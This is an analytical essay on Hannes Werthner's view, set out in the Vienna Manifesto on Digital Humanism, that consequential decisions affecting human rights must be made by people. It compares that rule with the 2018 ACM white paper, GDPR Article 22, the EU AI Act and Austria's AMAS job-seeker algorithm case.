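# Hannes Werthner's view that consequential decisions must remain human-made

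## The rule in the Vienna Manifesto and where it came from

Digital humanism is a movement that began at a workshop in Vienna in April 2019. Its members want human values and needs to shape technology. Its founding text, the Vienna Manifesto on Digital Humanism, has eleven principles. Under the fifth, a person must make any decision that may affect human rights, and an automated system may only help. This human-decision rule applies to consequential decisions, such as whether a family receives welfare, whom the police stop, and who gets a job or medical treatment.

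Hannes Werthner, who initiated the manifesto, is a retired professor of e-commerce at TU Wien, Vienna's university of technology. Vitt reported in *Vienna Workshop on Digital Humanism* (2019) that he was then dean of informatics and the workshop's main organiser. According to TU Wien's profile *Hannes Werthner*, his research covers e-commerce, online tourism, decision support (systems that advise a person, who then decides) and recommender systems (programs that choose which films or hotels a user sees first). The distinction between helping with a decision and taking it over therefore arises in his own field, where a program can rank ten hotels for a user or book the top one itself.

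### The 2018 white paper

The history starts a year before the workshop. On 8 March 2018, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM, 2018) announced a white paper that its European bodies had prepared with Informatics Europe, an association of university computing departments. The paper had eleven authors, including Werthner, and offered advice to European policy makers.

Larus, Hankin and colleagues (2018), in *When Computers Decide*, defined automated decision-making as decision-making "by purely technological means without human involvement". On that definition, software that advises a judge is only decision support. But they did not apply the definition very strictly, because elsewhere in the paper they wrote that automated decision-making systems can either augment human decisions or replace them. That makes sense only if the term covers both. The manifesto uses the term in the same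 loose way.

Most of the paper is about machine learning. In an ordinary program, a developer tries to foresee every situation and writes a response to each. Developers of a learned system instead give it many examples, reward it for correct answers and adjust its parameters until its predictions are good enough. The simplest example Larus and colleagues gave is a straight line through data on used cars, plotting sale price against mileage, which gives a likely price for a car that was not in the data. A deep neural network is also an equation, but a far larger one, with millions of inputs and no obvious physical or logical meaning. Reading the equation gives little insight into what the network will do, so one has to run it to find out.

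Learned models are also harder to test. Engineers check conventional software piece by piece before they assemble it, but they can test a learned model only as a whole, and it has too many possible inputs to try more than a fraction of them. The paper's example is a slightly defaced stop sign that no human driver would misread, but that one system took for a 45-mph speed limit sign. Larus and colleagues did see partial remedies. One is to tell a rejected loan applicant the smallest change that would have altered the result, such as an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000.

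They asked whether it is acceptable to let machines decide on their own to kill people, even in war. They left this open, and later put the regulation of autonomous weapons on a list of issues for legislators and courts. They were more outspoken about software that helps judges decide on sentences and imprisonment, which worried them because the process is opaque and possibly biased, and its results change lives. Such software only supports the decision, since the judge still passes sentence. The earlier paper is therefore more critical of it than the manifesto's rule, which, taken alone, would allow it as long as the judge makes the decision and answers for it.

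The ten recommendations ask for fairness standards, ethics committees, perhaps a new European agency, design methods that take social values into account, and clear legal responsibility, including a second look at the blanket disclaimers of liability that come with nearly all software. The rest concern economic effects, disclosure of data practices, public research money and education. None of them reserves a class of decisions for people. If anything the legal chapter points the other way, because it sets three conditions for complex systems that run "without human involvement":

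- Everyone from the creators to the users must be accountable for their part of the process.
- The system must be able to show the evidence for its choice over the alternatives.
- The system itself, along with the people behind it, must be socially and legally responsible for its decisions.

People write conditions for things they are prepared to permit. Part of the explanation may be in the foreword, where the authors set aside decisions based on personal information because the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already restricts fully automated ones. But that can't be the whole explanation, because they still discussed loans and criminal sentences.

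### The workshop and the 32 authors

TU Wien's informatics faculty held the workshop on 4 and 5 April 2019. Automated decisions were on the agenda from the first day. TU Wien's *Program* lists talks by Larus on international recommendations for regulating AI and by the Naples philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini on the growing autonomy of machines and the protection of human autonomy. On the second afternoon, Werthner and Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, led a closing discussion of the text, then called the "Vienna Declaration". More than 100 people from universities, government, industry and civil society attended. According to TU Wien's *Summary*, the participants finished the text together online over the following weeks.

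The version dated May 2019 lists 32 names, with Werthner's first and Larus, Vardi and Tamburrini among the others. TU Wien credits the participants as a group and does not name a drafter for the principle on decisions, so it is safest to treat the rule as a joint position that Werthner signed and later restated in his own writing. According to TU Wien's *Vienna Manifesto on Digital Humanism* page, the manifesto has more than 1000 signatories.

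### Who decides, who answers, what machines may do

TU Wien's *Vienna Manifesto on Digital Humanism* (2019) sets out the human-decision rule in three sentences. The first states that humans "must continue" to make decisions "with consequences that have the potential to affect individual or collective human rights".

The sentence appears to let any human make the decision, since it does not require a judge, a trained official or someone independent of the company that sells the software. The bigger difficulty is the word "potential", which has no lower limit. Larus and colleagues had discussed the Facebook algorithm that ranks items in a person's news feed and, by their account, filters out competing views. That plausibly affects the freedom to receive information, yet hardly anyone would want a person to approve each item. The rule must therefore depend on some threshold of likelihood, but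 the authors did not give one. They also gave no threshold for seriousness, so the sentence treats a parking fine, which affects someone's property, the same way as a detention order, which affects someone's liberty. Approving a benefit affects a person's rights as surely as refusing it, so on a literal reading a machine may not approve one either.

The word "continue" presupposes that people were still making these decisions, which was only partly true by 2019. The 2018 paper opens by observing that computers make decisions, and its first example is whether an account holds enough money for a transfer. The rule could mean that institutions must hand back to people any decisions already automated, or only that they must not automate more. The wording fits the second reading better, though the purpose of the rule seems to fit the first.

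The next sentence is "Decision makers must be responsible and accountable for their decisions." To be accountable, an identifiable person or body has to justify a decision and bear its consequences. In 2018 Werthner and his co-authors had spread this duty over creators, manufacturers, operators, maintainers and users. The manifesto's sentence puts it on whoever decides. If a hiring manager follows a bad score and turns away a good applicant, the manager is accountable, and the sentence does not cover the firm that built the scoring system. Other principles partly cover the firm, with a demand for laws that secure the accountability of software and a reminder that practitioners share responsibility for what they build. But how the blame divides between the person who decided and the people who built the system remains unsettled.

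The German text is stricter. *Wiener Manifest für Digitalen Humanismus*, which Werthner and his co-authors republished with light edits in 2026, requires decision makers to be "verantwortlich und haftbar" (responsible and liable). Being accountable may mean only having to explain oneself, but an official who is liable may have to pay damages, and so has much more reason to check the machine's recommendation.

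The last of the three sentences reads, "Automated decision making systems should only support human decision making, not replace it." Under the 2018 definition this is close to a contradiction, because a system that only supports a human decision is not doing automated decision-making. The Vienna Manifesto presumably uses the term in a looser sense, for software capable of deciding, whatever its role. The sentence also has "should" where the other two have "must", and it does not repeat the restriction to human rights. Taken alone, it would rule out self-driving cars and the automatic check on a bank transfer. It makes more sense if it covers only the decisions described in the opening sentence.

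The manifesto is least clear about how much a person has to do before a decision counts as theirs. It sets no minimum of time, information or authority. Suppose a company receives 1000 applications for a post, its software discards 900, and a recruiter reads the other 100 and picks one. A human made the hire, but the software alone rejected the 900. Or suppose a caseworker sees a recommendation on every file and has two minutes to accept it or write a justification for departing from it. The manifesto doesn't settle whether that counts as supporting the caseworker's decision. Larus and colleagues had already described how this can go wrong in aviation. Flight control systems are so reliable that pilots, though formally in command, often do little but monitor them. In some of the rare emergencies, the pilots could not intervene effectively because they lacked the context for a quick decision,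 and some of those cases ended in fatal accidents.

The difference between written and learned systems also matters here, although the Vienna Manifesto does not draw on it. When a pension office runs a program that applies a formula from a statute, one can argue that people made the decision in advance, because legislators chose the formula and a programmer copied it out. The argument is much weaker for a learned model, because no one chose how it should respond to such a case. A rule aimed at learned systems could therefore exempt a lot of routine administration, but the manifesto's rule makes no such exception.

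None of this is unusual for a manifesto. The Vienna Manifesto is, in its own words, "a call to deliberate and to act", and it fits eleven principles onto a single page. But this means two institutions could both say they follow the rule and use very different procedures.

### Later wordings

Later versions mostly shorten the rule. Neidhardt (2021), a TU Wien computer scientist and one of the 32 authors, presented only its opening sentence at a workshop that June, under the heading of regulation and public control. Werthner did the same in *Digital Transformation, Digital Humanism*, his chapter for a 2024 textbook. He put the rule under "Regulation and public oversight", next to the demand that authorities break up technology monopolies, and wrote that decisions which "could affect" human rights "must still be made by humans". The wording is so close to the German on Neidhardt's slides that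 it may well be a translation back into English.

The sentences on accountability and on the role of machines are missing from both. Werthner introduced his list as a summary of the principles, so the omission is weak evidence that he changed his mind. The heading "Regulation" may matter more, because it makes the principle something for the state to enforce. In 2019 the principle was addressed to no one in particular and could be read as a professional ethic for whoever uses such systems. Metakides (2026), a colleague in the movement, gives the shortest version in *Digital Humanism an introduction*: "Decisions affecting human rights must be made by humans." This leaves out "potential" and "continue", which removes two of the puzzles above, though the wording is probably just brief because it was written for a lecture slide.

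Only the version for lay readers changes the content. Its English text, the *Vienna Manifesto on Digital Humanism* hosted by CAIML (TU Wien's centre for artificial intelligence and machine learning), applies the principle to decisions that can "seriously affect" human rights, and gives policing, welfare, hiring and health care as examples. This partly sets a threshold for how serious a decision must be for the principle to apply. But the text says only that such decisions must not be left "entirely to machines", and a caseworker who glances at each file before clicking would seem to satisfy that. The 2019 wording is stricter because it requires the human to make the decision.

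The weaker reading is probably not the intended one, though the wording allows it. The same paragraph says that people must remain responsible and accountable, "with automated systems only providing support", which implies that people make the decisions. The German counterpart, CAIML's *Wiener Manifest für Digitalen Humanismus*, also has the soft phrase "nicht vollständig" (not completely), but it then rules out the weaker reading by adding that automated systems may only support, not replace ("nicht ersetzen"). Someone who reads only the English could still conclude that the weaker rule was meant.

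The lay version bears no date and no personal names. TU Wien attributes it to EUDHIT, the European Digital Humanism Initiative, which CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, records as EU-funded. KInIT, a Slovak research institute and EUDHIT partner, dates the project from May 2025 to October 2027. Prem's lecture slides, *Fragile Humans, Powerful Machines*, list a "simple manifesto" among the project's outputs by July 2026, which places the text between the spring of 2025 and the summer of 2026. TU Wien is one of about a dozen partners in EUDHIT, and nothing links the word "entirely" to Werthner personally. His own 2024 restatement keeps the threshold at "could affect" and still has humans make the decision.

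## Werthner's reasons for keeping people in charge of decisions

Werthner never sets out a formal argument for the human-decision rule. In his 2024 chapter the rule is one bullet point among the manifesto's principles, and his reasons are scattered through passages on the Web, software and the history of computing. Four of them bear on who should decide. He thinks that people shape their own lives, that nobody can follow how a black-box system reaches its results, that software distances its makers from the people it affects, and that society is free to build machines that help people instead of replacing them. Readers have to reconstruct an argument for the rule from these reasons, and some steps are missing.

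### Authorship and accountability

Werthner takes from humanism and the Enlightenment the idea that human beings are responsible for what they do and believe. He writes that people have the freedom, the right and the responsibility to think for themselves, and that they shape their own lives. An open, democratic society, he argues, depends on personal autonomy and the freedom to make decisions. He wrote almost the same sentences with Ludger Hagedorn, of Vienna's Institute for Human Sciences, in the preface to *Co-Evolution* (2023), a German translation of an essay by the Berkeley computer scientist Edward Lee. The preface also lists the danger that automated systems will restrict human decision-making among the harms of digitalisation.

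Werthner uses the Web as an example of people losing authorship of their decisions. Users feel free, but a recommender system picks what each person sees by working out which items or users are similar. An algorithm that most users know nothing about therefore makes a choice they would otherwise have made consciously.

In that example the machine takes over from the very person whose life is at stake. In a welfare office it takes over from an official. The applicant is not the author of the decision in either case, and a caseworker's refusal limits her life as much as a program's would. So authorship is a good reason to let patients choose their treatment, or users their news feed, but it says little about caseworkers and recruiters. For them the argument has to run through responsibility:

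1. Someone must answer for a decision that affects a person's rights.
2. Only people can answer for anything, because only people act freely and for reasons.
3. Therefore a person must make the decision.

Even if the premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because people often answer for things they did not decide. An employer pays for an employee's negligence. A benefits agency could likewise let software decide every claim and accept full liability for its mistakes.

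The gap is easier to close if answering for a decision means only accepting liability for its consequences than if it also means justifying the decision, which is harder to arrange afterward. The head of the agency could explain why it bought the software and how often the software errs, but not why the software refused a particular applicant, unless the system's output includes the grounds. An official who read the file can explain what decided the case, and can change her mind when the applicant points out an error. The argument therefore works if institutions owe the person affected a justification from someone who could have decided otherwise. Werthner does not state this premise, but without it the rule is hard to defend when insurance would cover the harm a machine's decisions cause.

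Authorship can also be collective. Werthner writes that people must make decisions "as individuals and as a society", and a parliament that votes to automate parking permits has made such a decision. On this reading, authorship requires public control over what to automate, but no person has to decide each case.

### Black boxes

In his list of problems with information technology, Werthner writes that automating human thought may produce autonomous decision-making systems, which raise substantial legal and ethical questions. He thinks the problem is worse where AI relies on black-box algorithms, because people do not understand the decisions "proposed and taken". If we also accept that nobody should lose a right for reasons that no one can give, it follows that such a system should not make the final decision.

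The phrase "proposed and taken" is broader than the rule because it includes decisions that a machine proposes but a person takes. A caseworker who refuses someone on the basis of an unexplained score can't justify the refusal any better than the machine could. The black-box argument therefore also counts against opaque decision support, which the human-decision rule allows. It supports requiring an explanation whether a person or a machine decides.

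Werthner treats explanation as a research problem. Explainability is the first topic on the roadmap that he and his colleagues drew up at a workshop in March 2022, and he calls it a hard issue for data-driven models, which contain no explicit logic. If researchers solve it, opacity will no longer be a reason to keep people in charge, and it never was one for programs with readable rules. Werthner says that opacity makes things "worse", so he presumably thinks some problem would remain even with a perfectly transparent machine. He doesn't say what that problem is, though it could plausibly be accountability.

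Opacity is also harmless in some tasks. The abstract for Werthner's November 2025 keynote at DIGHUM-RES25, a research conference on digital humanism, mentions AI results on the SAT problem that surpassed the work of human competition winners (DIGHUM-RES25, *Program for Friday, November 21st*, 2025). SAT is the problem of finding whether some combination of true and false values makes a logical formula true. If a machine proposes a combination, anyone can plug it in and check, without knowing how the machine found it. A hiring decision has no such check, because the company never sees how the rejected applicant would have done the job. The black-box objection is therefore strongest where nobody can test the result independently, as is the case for many consequential decisions.

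### Distance from the consequences

Software engineers seldom meet the people their programs affect, and may have finished the work years before those effects occur. Werthner describes this as control from a great distance "both in time and space". He calls it "abstracted power", a term he borrows from Peterson, Ferreira and his manifesto co-author Vardi. They use it to mean influence over a system, process or dataset that "obscures or distances the human actor from consequences" of that influence.

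Werthner uses the idea to explain what kind of discipline computer science is, and does not connect it to the rule that humans must make consequential decisions. The connection would presumably be that people take more care over a decision when they see its consequences. Unlike the developer of the scoring model, a caseworker who has to tell a family that it will get no money has a reason to look at the file again.

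But putting a caseworker at the end of the process does not reduce the developer's power. It may even hide that power better, since the family now has a person in front of them to blame. Werthner's chapter gives a similar example, though he uses it to make a point about sovereignty. During the Covid-19 pandemic, European governments introduced contact-tracing apps, but by his account Apple and Google decided on the architecture and functions. Those governments had plenty of people to make decisions but lacked control over the terms on which they could decide. The natural remedies for abstracted power are liability for the makers, public oversight, and a say in the design for the people it will affect.

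### Autonomous weapons

Killing is the only use of AI for which Werthner cites a call for an outright ban. He quotes a tweet by António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, from 25 March 2019, ten days before the Vienna workshop. Guterres wrote that international law should prohibit machines with the power to "take lives without human involvement". Werthner also cites the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots with approval. This position is firmer than that of the 2018 white paper, which left the question open.

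Werthner cites Guterres without adding an argument of his own, but autonomous weapons are a useful test of the rest of his reasoning. Suppose such a weapon could produce a full explanation of why it fired, and its manufacturer accepted unlimited liability. Most people who object to these weapons would still object. Someone killed by the weapon can't appeal or be compensated, so in this case neither explainability nor liability can replace a human decision beforehand.

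How far this applies to civilian life depends on whether an error can be corrected. An agency can repay a benefit it wrongly withheld, but it can't so easily undo an eviction that followed from the missing money, and a deportation or an amputation is harder still to reverse. The comparison with weapons therefore supports a human decider much more for some consequential decisions than for others, while the manifesto's rule treats them all alike. Guterres also asks for less than the rule does, at least in the words Werthner quotes, because he asks only for human involvement, and an officer who switches the weapon on in the morning is involved even if the machine picks every target.

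### Choosing to augment people

Werthner argues that automation is not inevitable, because technology is not "God given" and follows no technical or economic determinism. In an interview with Reisinger (2024), published as *Digital Humanism*, he gave the Internet as an example. Its designers chose to make it fault-tolerant rather than particularly efficient, so they decentralised it.

He likewise argues that there has always been an alternative to replacing people. Douglas Engelbart, a pioneer of human–computer interaction, wanted technology to enhance human capabilities. Vannevar Bush conceived the Memex, a machine for augmenting its user. Werthner sees Ben Shneiderman's work on keeping a human in the loop as continuing that tradition. He also mentions g0v, a Taiwanese community that builds platforms for citizens to take part in public life. One of its core members, Audrey Tang, became Taiwan's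 first digital minister.

Werthner adds an economic argument. Since the 1980s, he writes, income inequality has risen in practically all major advanced economies, productivity growth has halved and labour's share of income has fallen significantly. He admits the causes are hard to isolate, and blames deregulation and market concentration, with technology contributing. But he also cites Siddarth and colleagues (2021), who consider the focus on automation and replacing labour one of the most important causes and want technologies that complement and cooperate with people.

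None of this shows that a person should decide welfare claims. If technology follows no fixed course, society can choose to keep human decision-makers or to replace them. The economic figures concern jobs and wages, and would equally support keeping human travel agents, which few people consider a matter of human rights. The argument is mainly useful against institutions that claim they had no alternative to automating their decisions. It also gives engineers a model for decision support, in which the tool leaves its user more capable than before.

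Werthner adopted the idea that humans and machines evolve together from Lee, whose essay also poses a difficulty for this part of the argument. According to Werthner and Hagedorn's preface, Lee thinks that attempts to contain technology's harms have failed because they blamed the immoral acts of individuals, and that one can at best nudge the whole process in a better direction. A rule that makes each decision maker answer for each decision looks like the approach Lee has given up on. In a partial reply, Werthner writes in his chapter that unequal economic and social power steers co-evolution, and so politics can steer it elsewhere. That is a reason for regulation, and the rule fits regulation best as a duty that the state imposes on institutions.

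### Nida-Rümelin's stronger argument

Julian Nida-Rümelin, a Munich philosopher and former German minister of state for culture, offers a more ambitious defence. Werthner told Reisinger that the 2018 book *Digital Humanism*, by Nida-Rümelin and Nathalie Weidenfeld, helped prompt the Vienna initiative, and he cites it in his chapter for the link between humanism and responsibility. In the English edition, Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld describe the book as the movement's groundwork. Nida-Rümelin writes in his keynote abstract, in DIGHUM-RES25's *Program for Thursday, November 20th* (2025), that human agency is the core of humanism.

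In *Introduction to Digital Humanism* (2024), the textbook that Werthner edited with Carlo Ghezzi and colleagues, Nida-Rümelin and Klaus Staudacher conclude that people should not let AI make ethical decisions. Their conceptual claim is that algorithms cannot decide at all. On this view, deciding means weighing reasons and being free to act on them, while an algorithm only computes an output from an input and has no reasons of its own. Their moral claim is that algorithmic decisions on ethical matters conflict with human dignity. This claim depends on the premises that dignity entitles people to the judgement of someone who can recognise them as persons, and that a computation can't do this.

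The conceptual claim depends on what "free" means. If it means free from prior causes, it is doubtful whether people are free either. If it means able to respond to reasons, it is an open question whether a machine could ever do so, and a definition can't settle it. Granting that algorithms never decide avoids this dispute, but it implies that the people who installed the software made every decision it appears to make. A fully automated welfare office would then satisfy the rule that humans must decide, which is the opposite of what the manifesto intends. The claim does prevent people from blaming the computer, but that is a point about liability.

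The dignity claim is more promising, because it would still hold if explanations were perfect and compensation generous. It is most convincing for moral judgements about a particular person, such as whether a prisoner has changed or whether a parent is fit to keep a child. It is weaker for a pension set by a statutory formula, because a clerk who applies the formula has no room for judgement, and it is hard to see what dignity the pensioner gains from the clerk's involvement. The claim therefore covers fewer decisions than the manifesto's rule does. It is also hard to reconcile with the conceptual claim. If there are no algorithmic decisions, they cannot violate anyone's dignity, so the objection must be to the institution that lets a computation settle the matter.

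Werthner doesn't need the conceptual claim, and his own language conflicts with it. He describes the computer as a machine that can act without human intervention once someone has programmed it, and says that it "automates and simulates human thinking", though a footnote limits this to aspects of thinking. He worries that machines can take over decisions. The dignity claim would help him, since he otherwise has little to say against a transparent and fully insured machine. But the more modest premise from the accountability argument would give him much of the same support. It holds that someone who could have decided otherwise must justify the decision, and leaves open what machines can do in principle.

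### Generative AI and agents

Generative AI seems to have changed Werthner's view of computer science more than his rule that consequential decisions must remain human-made. The 2024 chapter already discusses ChatGPT, both as a writing assistant that spares people tedious work and as a system that simulates human mental abilities. *Digital Humanism*, a set of slides for a September 2025 summer school (Woltran, Werthner and Metakides, 2025), repeats the rule unchanged. In a review reproduced on the bookseller's page for Werthner's 2025 book, also titled *Digital Humanism*, the sociologist Helga Nowotny praises him for insisting that people cannot offload responsibility to machines. Another reviewer, Metakides, quotes his line that the goal should not be hard work for a minimum wage "while robots write poems and paint". Both points continue his arguments of 2024.

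The newer idea appears in the November 2025 keynote, "The Role of Computer Science in the Age of AI". TU Wien's *Digital Humanism Initiative* page lists a January 2026 preprint with the same title. According to the keynote abstract, computer science used to aim for correctness, certainty and provability, but uncertain statements based on probability are now replacing these. Werthner also took part in a March 2026 workshop on the same theme. The organisers' text, Schloss Dagstuhl's *The Role of Computer Science in the New World* (2026), describes a shift to "probabilistic, opaque systems".

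This adds to the black-box argument. When engineers can prove that a program applies a statute correctly, an official has good reason to rely on it without following each step. A system that is only probably right gives no such guarantee for the individual case, even if its workings are well explained. But human officials aren't proven correct either, so the loss of certainty is a reason to prefer them only if they make fewer or less harmful mistakes.

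The keynote abstract does not mention the human-decision rule or agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. The rule is harder to maintain with agents than with chatbots. An agent in a benefits office might request records, judge them incomplete, close the file and send the letter, and any of these steps could cost someone money. *Responsibility, Habit, and Control* (Dodig-Crnkovic, 2026) considers a harder case, in which people hand critical functions to autonomous systems and cannot intervene in real time. They can then only set limits in advance. If that counts as making the decision, the rule permits almost any degree of automation. Under the accountability argument it doesn't count, because nobody considered the applicant's case and could have decided it differently. An agency that accepted that argument could let the agent gather the records, but an official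 would have to decide whether to close the file.

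## How EU law compares with Werthner's rule

No EU law requires a person to make every decision that may affect human rights. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions that a machine makes alone. The AI Act (*Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*) bans a few uses of AI and sets requirements for many others. Both laws let machines make some consequential decisions, as long as someone controls the risks and the people affected can contest the result.

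There is a good case for that approach. Suppose a benefits agency receives 10,000 claims a month, and 9,000 of them clearly meet the conditions. On a literal reading of the manifesto's rule, officials would have to approve all 9,000, and families would wait longer for money they are owed. If a machine approves the clear cases, officials have more time for refusals and complaints, where a second look is more likely to change the decision. People who complain often know things that the file leaves out. And if the law makes the developer test the software, one correction can fix the same error in every file, whereas a caseworker who spots it can fix only the file she is handling.

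The weak point of the EU approach is that contesting a decision takes knowledge and effort. A job applicant may not know that software rejected her, and a family that has lost its flat gains little from winning an appeal a year later. The case for the approach therefore depends on what the law requires organisations to tell people, and on whether anyone with the power to change the result will listen.

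### Whether a person must decide

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's own examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment with no human involved. The EU Court of Justice treats the article as a general prohibition, which applies even if nobody invokes it. But there are three exceptions:

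- The decision is necessary for a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards.
- The person has explicitly consented.

Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply if the decision uses sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin.

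Germany has used the exception for national law. Section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act lets an authority issue a fully automated decision if a statute permits it and the official would have had no discretion. It thus distinguishes applying a formula from judging a case, which the manifesto fails to do.

The best argument for Werthner's rule is that someone who could have decided otherwise should justify the decision. The human intervention in Article 22 also partly meets this demand. Under the GDPR, such a person may become involved only after the machine has decided, and only if the applicant asks. Werthner's rule involves that person from the start, for every applicant. The difference is small for a refused phone contract, but much larger for decisions that are hard to reverse or for applicants who are unlikely to complain.

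The word "solely" leaves a loophole, because an organisation could have an employee sign off whatever the machine produces. The word "entirely" in the manifesto's version for lay readers leaves a similar one. The Court of Justice considered a form of this problem in case C-634/21, decided on 7 December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells banks a score that estimates how likely a person is to repay. A bank refused a loan to someone with a poor score, who then asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

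The Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding about the contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal. The judges also saw a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. SCHUFA would then owe the applicant no explanation, and the bank could not give one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

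EU law is stricter than the manifesto, which sets no minimum for the human's part in a decision. The SCHUFA test depends on how much the score influences the decision, regardless of who formally makes it. The test has no exact threshold, so an organisation whose staff depart from the score in one case out of ten can't be sure whether the score counts as an automated decision.

The AI Act instead requires human oversight of high-risk systems, as one of its strictest duties short of a ban. According to the European Commission's page *Article 14*, part of its online edition of the amended Act, the provider (the company that develops the system or markets it under its name) must enable the people in charge of oversight to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice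 even when it is wrong.

These requirements concern what a person is able to do, so a system that ranks applicants can meet Article 14 even if nobody reopens most of its rankings, as long as a qualified person could. The article comes closest to requiring a human decision for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. However, EU or national lawmakers who consider the second check disproportionate can waive it for police, border and asylum authorities.

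The Commission's *Article 26* adds duties for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, though it remains free to organise its own resources. Police may not take a decision with adverse legal effects "based solely on the output" of biometric identification from recordings. Article 5 has a similar rule for real-time identification.

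Article 5 also bans two practices that might be unacceptable even if a human made the final decision. One is using a system to assess a person's risk of offending solely from a profile or personality traits. A system may still support a human assessment that already rests on verifiable facts linked to a crime. An officer using such a system therefore needs separate evidence, which is more than the manifesto requires.

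The other practice is social scoring. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban covers systems meant to rate people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics. It applies only if the score also leads to unfavourable treatment that is unjustified, disproportionate or unrelated to the context the data came from. The wording contains no exemption for scores where an official makes the final decision, whereas the manifesto's rule, taken alone, would allow them as decision support.

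### Which decisions are covered

Unlike the 2019 manifesto, Article 22 of the GDPR requires that a decision have a legal or similarly significant effect on the person, which leaves out most news feeds and film recommendations. A legal effect can still be small, so the GDPR does not fully solve the problem of the parking fine either. The regulation also covers only personal data, and a separate directive with a similar prohibition governs police work.

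The AI Act instead lists uses that are normally high-risk in Annex III, including recruitment, credit scoring, access to public benefits, law enforcement, migration and the courts. Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The list is easier to apply than the phrase "potential to affect", but a system that harms people in a way the legislators didn't foresee falls outside it until someone amends the list.

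A provider can also argue that its Annex III system poses no significant risk, perhaps because it only prepares a file for a human assessor. The provider makes this judgement itself, but must document it and register the system. It can't claim this exemption for systems that profile people. The Act therefore classifies decision support by how much it influences the outcome, whereas the manifesto puts a spelling checker for caseworkers in the same permitted class as a score that determines the outcome in nine cases out of ten.

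The widest gap concerns weapons. Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever uses them. According to the Act's preamble, international law is the more appropriate framework for military AI. That may be right as a matter of legal competence, but it means the Act does not regulate the one use for which Werthner cites a call for an outright ban. A contributor to Verfassungsblog, a blog on constitutional law, also argues that it is hard in practice to tell national security, which the Act excludes, from public security, which it doesn't.

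### Who answers and what the affected person can do

The manifesto holds whoever makes a decision accountable for it, while EU law mostly holds organisations accountable. Under the GDPR, the organisation that decides how and why to process personal data is responsible, and anyone who suffers damage from a breach of the regulation can claim compensation. The AI Act splits duties between provider and deployer, so a firm that sells a faulty system for scoring job applicants has its own obligations. The Act does not make the employee who oversees the system personally answerable to rejected applicants.

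It does not give the applicant a claim for damages either. A new product liability directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, makes it easier to sue over defective software, but only for injury, property damage or lost data, not for a wrongly refused job.

The applicant does have a right to an explanation. Article 86 of the AI Act applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of an Annex III system, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. This right applies whether a machine or a human made the decision, so it partly answers the black-box objection to decision support. Article 26 supports it by requiring deployers to tell people when a high-risk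 system makes or helps make a decision about them.

BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues for the right to an explanation on behalf of European consumer groups. People who can't see why an algorithm turned them down cannot challenge an unfair or mistaken result. But Article 86 entitles them only to an explanation. To get a fresh decision by a person, they would need Article 22 or an ordinary appeal. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*, a law firm's guide, describes the Act's other remedy, a complaint to the market surveillance authority. Anyone with grounds to think someone has broken the Act can complain, but the authority polices the AI system and does not decide individual cases, such as who gets a job.

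A contributor to AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms in society, expects Article 86 to have limited practical effect because it applies only to high-risk systems and the GDPR already contains a similar right. The Court of Justice strengthened that older right in February 2025, in the case of an Austrian customer who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract after an automated credit check. It ruled that people in this position can demand an understandable account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. But the GDPR right is tied to automated decisions, so Article 86 adds most where a human decided with a machine's help, the arrangement the manifesto recommends.

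### The Austrian job-seeker algorithm

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, planned a system called AMAS that fits this description. It used regression, a standard statistical method, to estimate each unemployed person's chances on the labour market. According to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*, it sorted people into groups with high, medium and low chances, and the middle group was to get most of the support. Advisers would still make the final decision, for example on whether someone received expensive training as a skilled worker.

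The AMS wanted to introduce the system nationwide at the start of 2021. In August 2020 the data protection authority stopped it, because it found no sufficient legal basis and considered the sorting a prohibited automated decision. The Federal Administrative Court sided with the AMS that December. Three years later the Higher Administrative Court overturned this judgment and sent the case back, shortly after the SCHUFA ruling had made the score's influence on advisers the central issue.

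In the latest ruling, on 1 September 2025, the Federal Administrative Court again found for the AMS, according to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025). The court held that there was no prohibited automated decision because advisers had kept full authority to decide and could override the recommendation using additional information. It did not allow an ordinary appeal, though the data protection authority could still attempt an extraordinary one. Eurofound adds that the ruling supports the system's "continued use", but the AMS had to delete the data and everything it had developed in 2020, and its head, Johannes Kopf, told the press that he would not revive the project.

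The manifesto's rule probably leads to the same result. Losing a training place can damage someone's livelihood, so the rule plausibly applies, and AMAS was designed to support an adviser who then decides. To object on Werthner's behalf, someone would have to show that advisers would not really have been deciding. Nobody knows how often they would have overruled the system in daily work because the nationwide launch never happened, so the court had to judge a power to override that advisers had had little chance to use.

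Giving advisers the final decision also does not affect the most important choice, which was the AMS management's decision to give people with low chances less of the main support than people with medium chances. A job-seeker in the low group could ask her adviser to move her, but the adviser could not reconsider the policy. People made that choice too, so it satisfies Werthner's rule. Whether the policy was fair is a separate question that only public control over the AMS could address.

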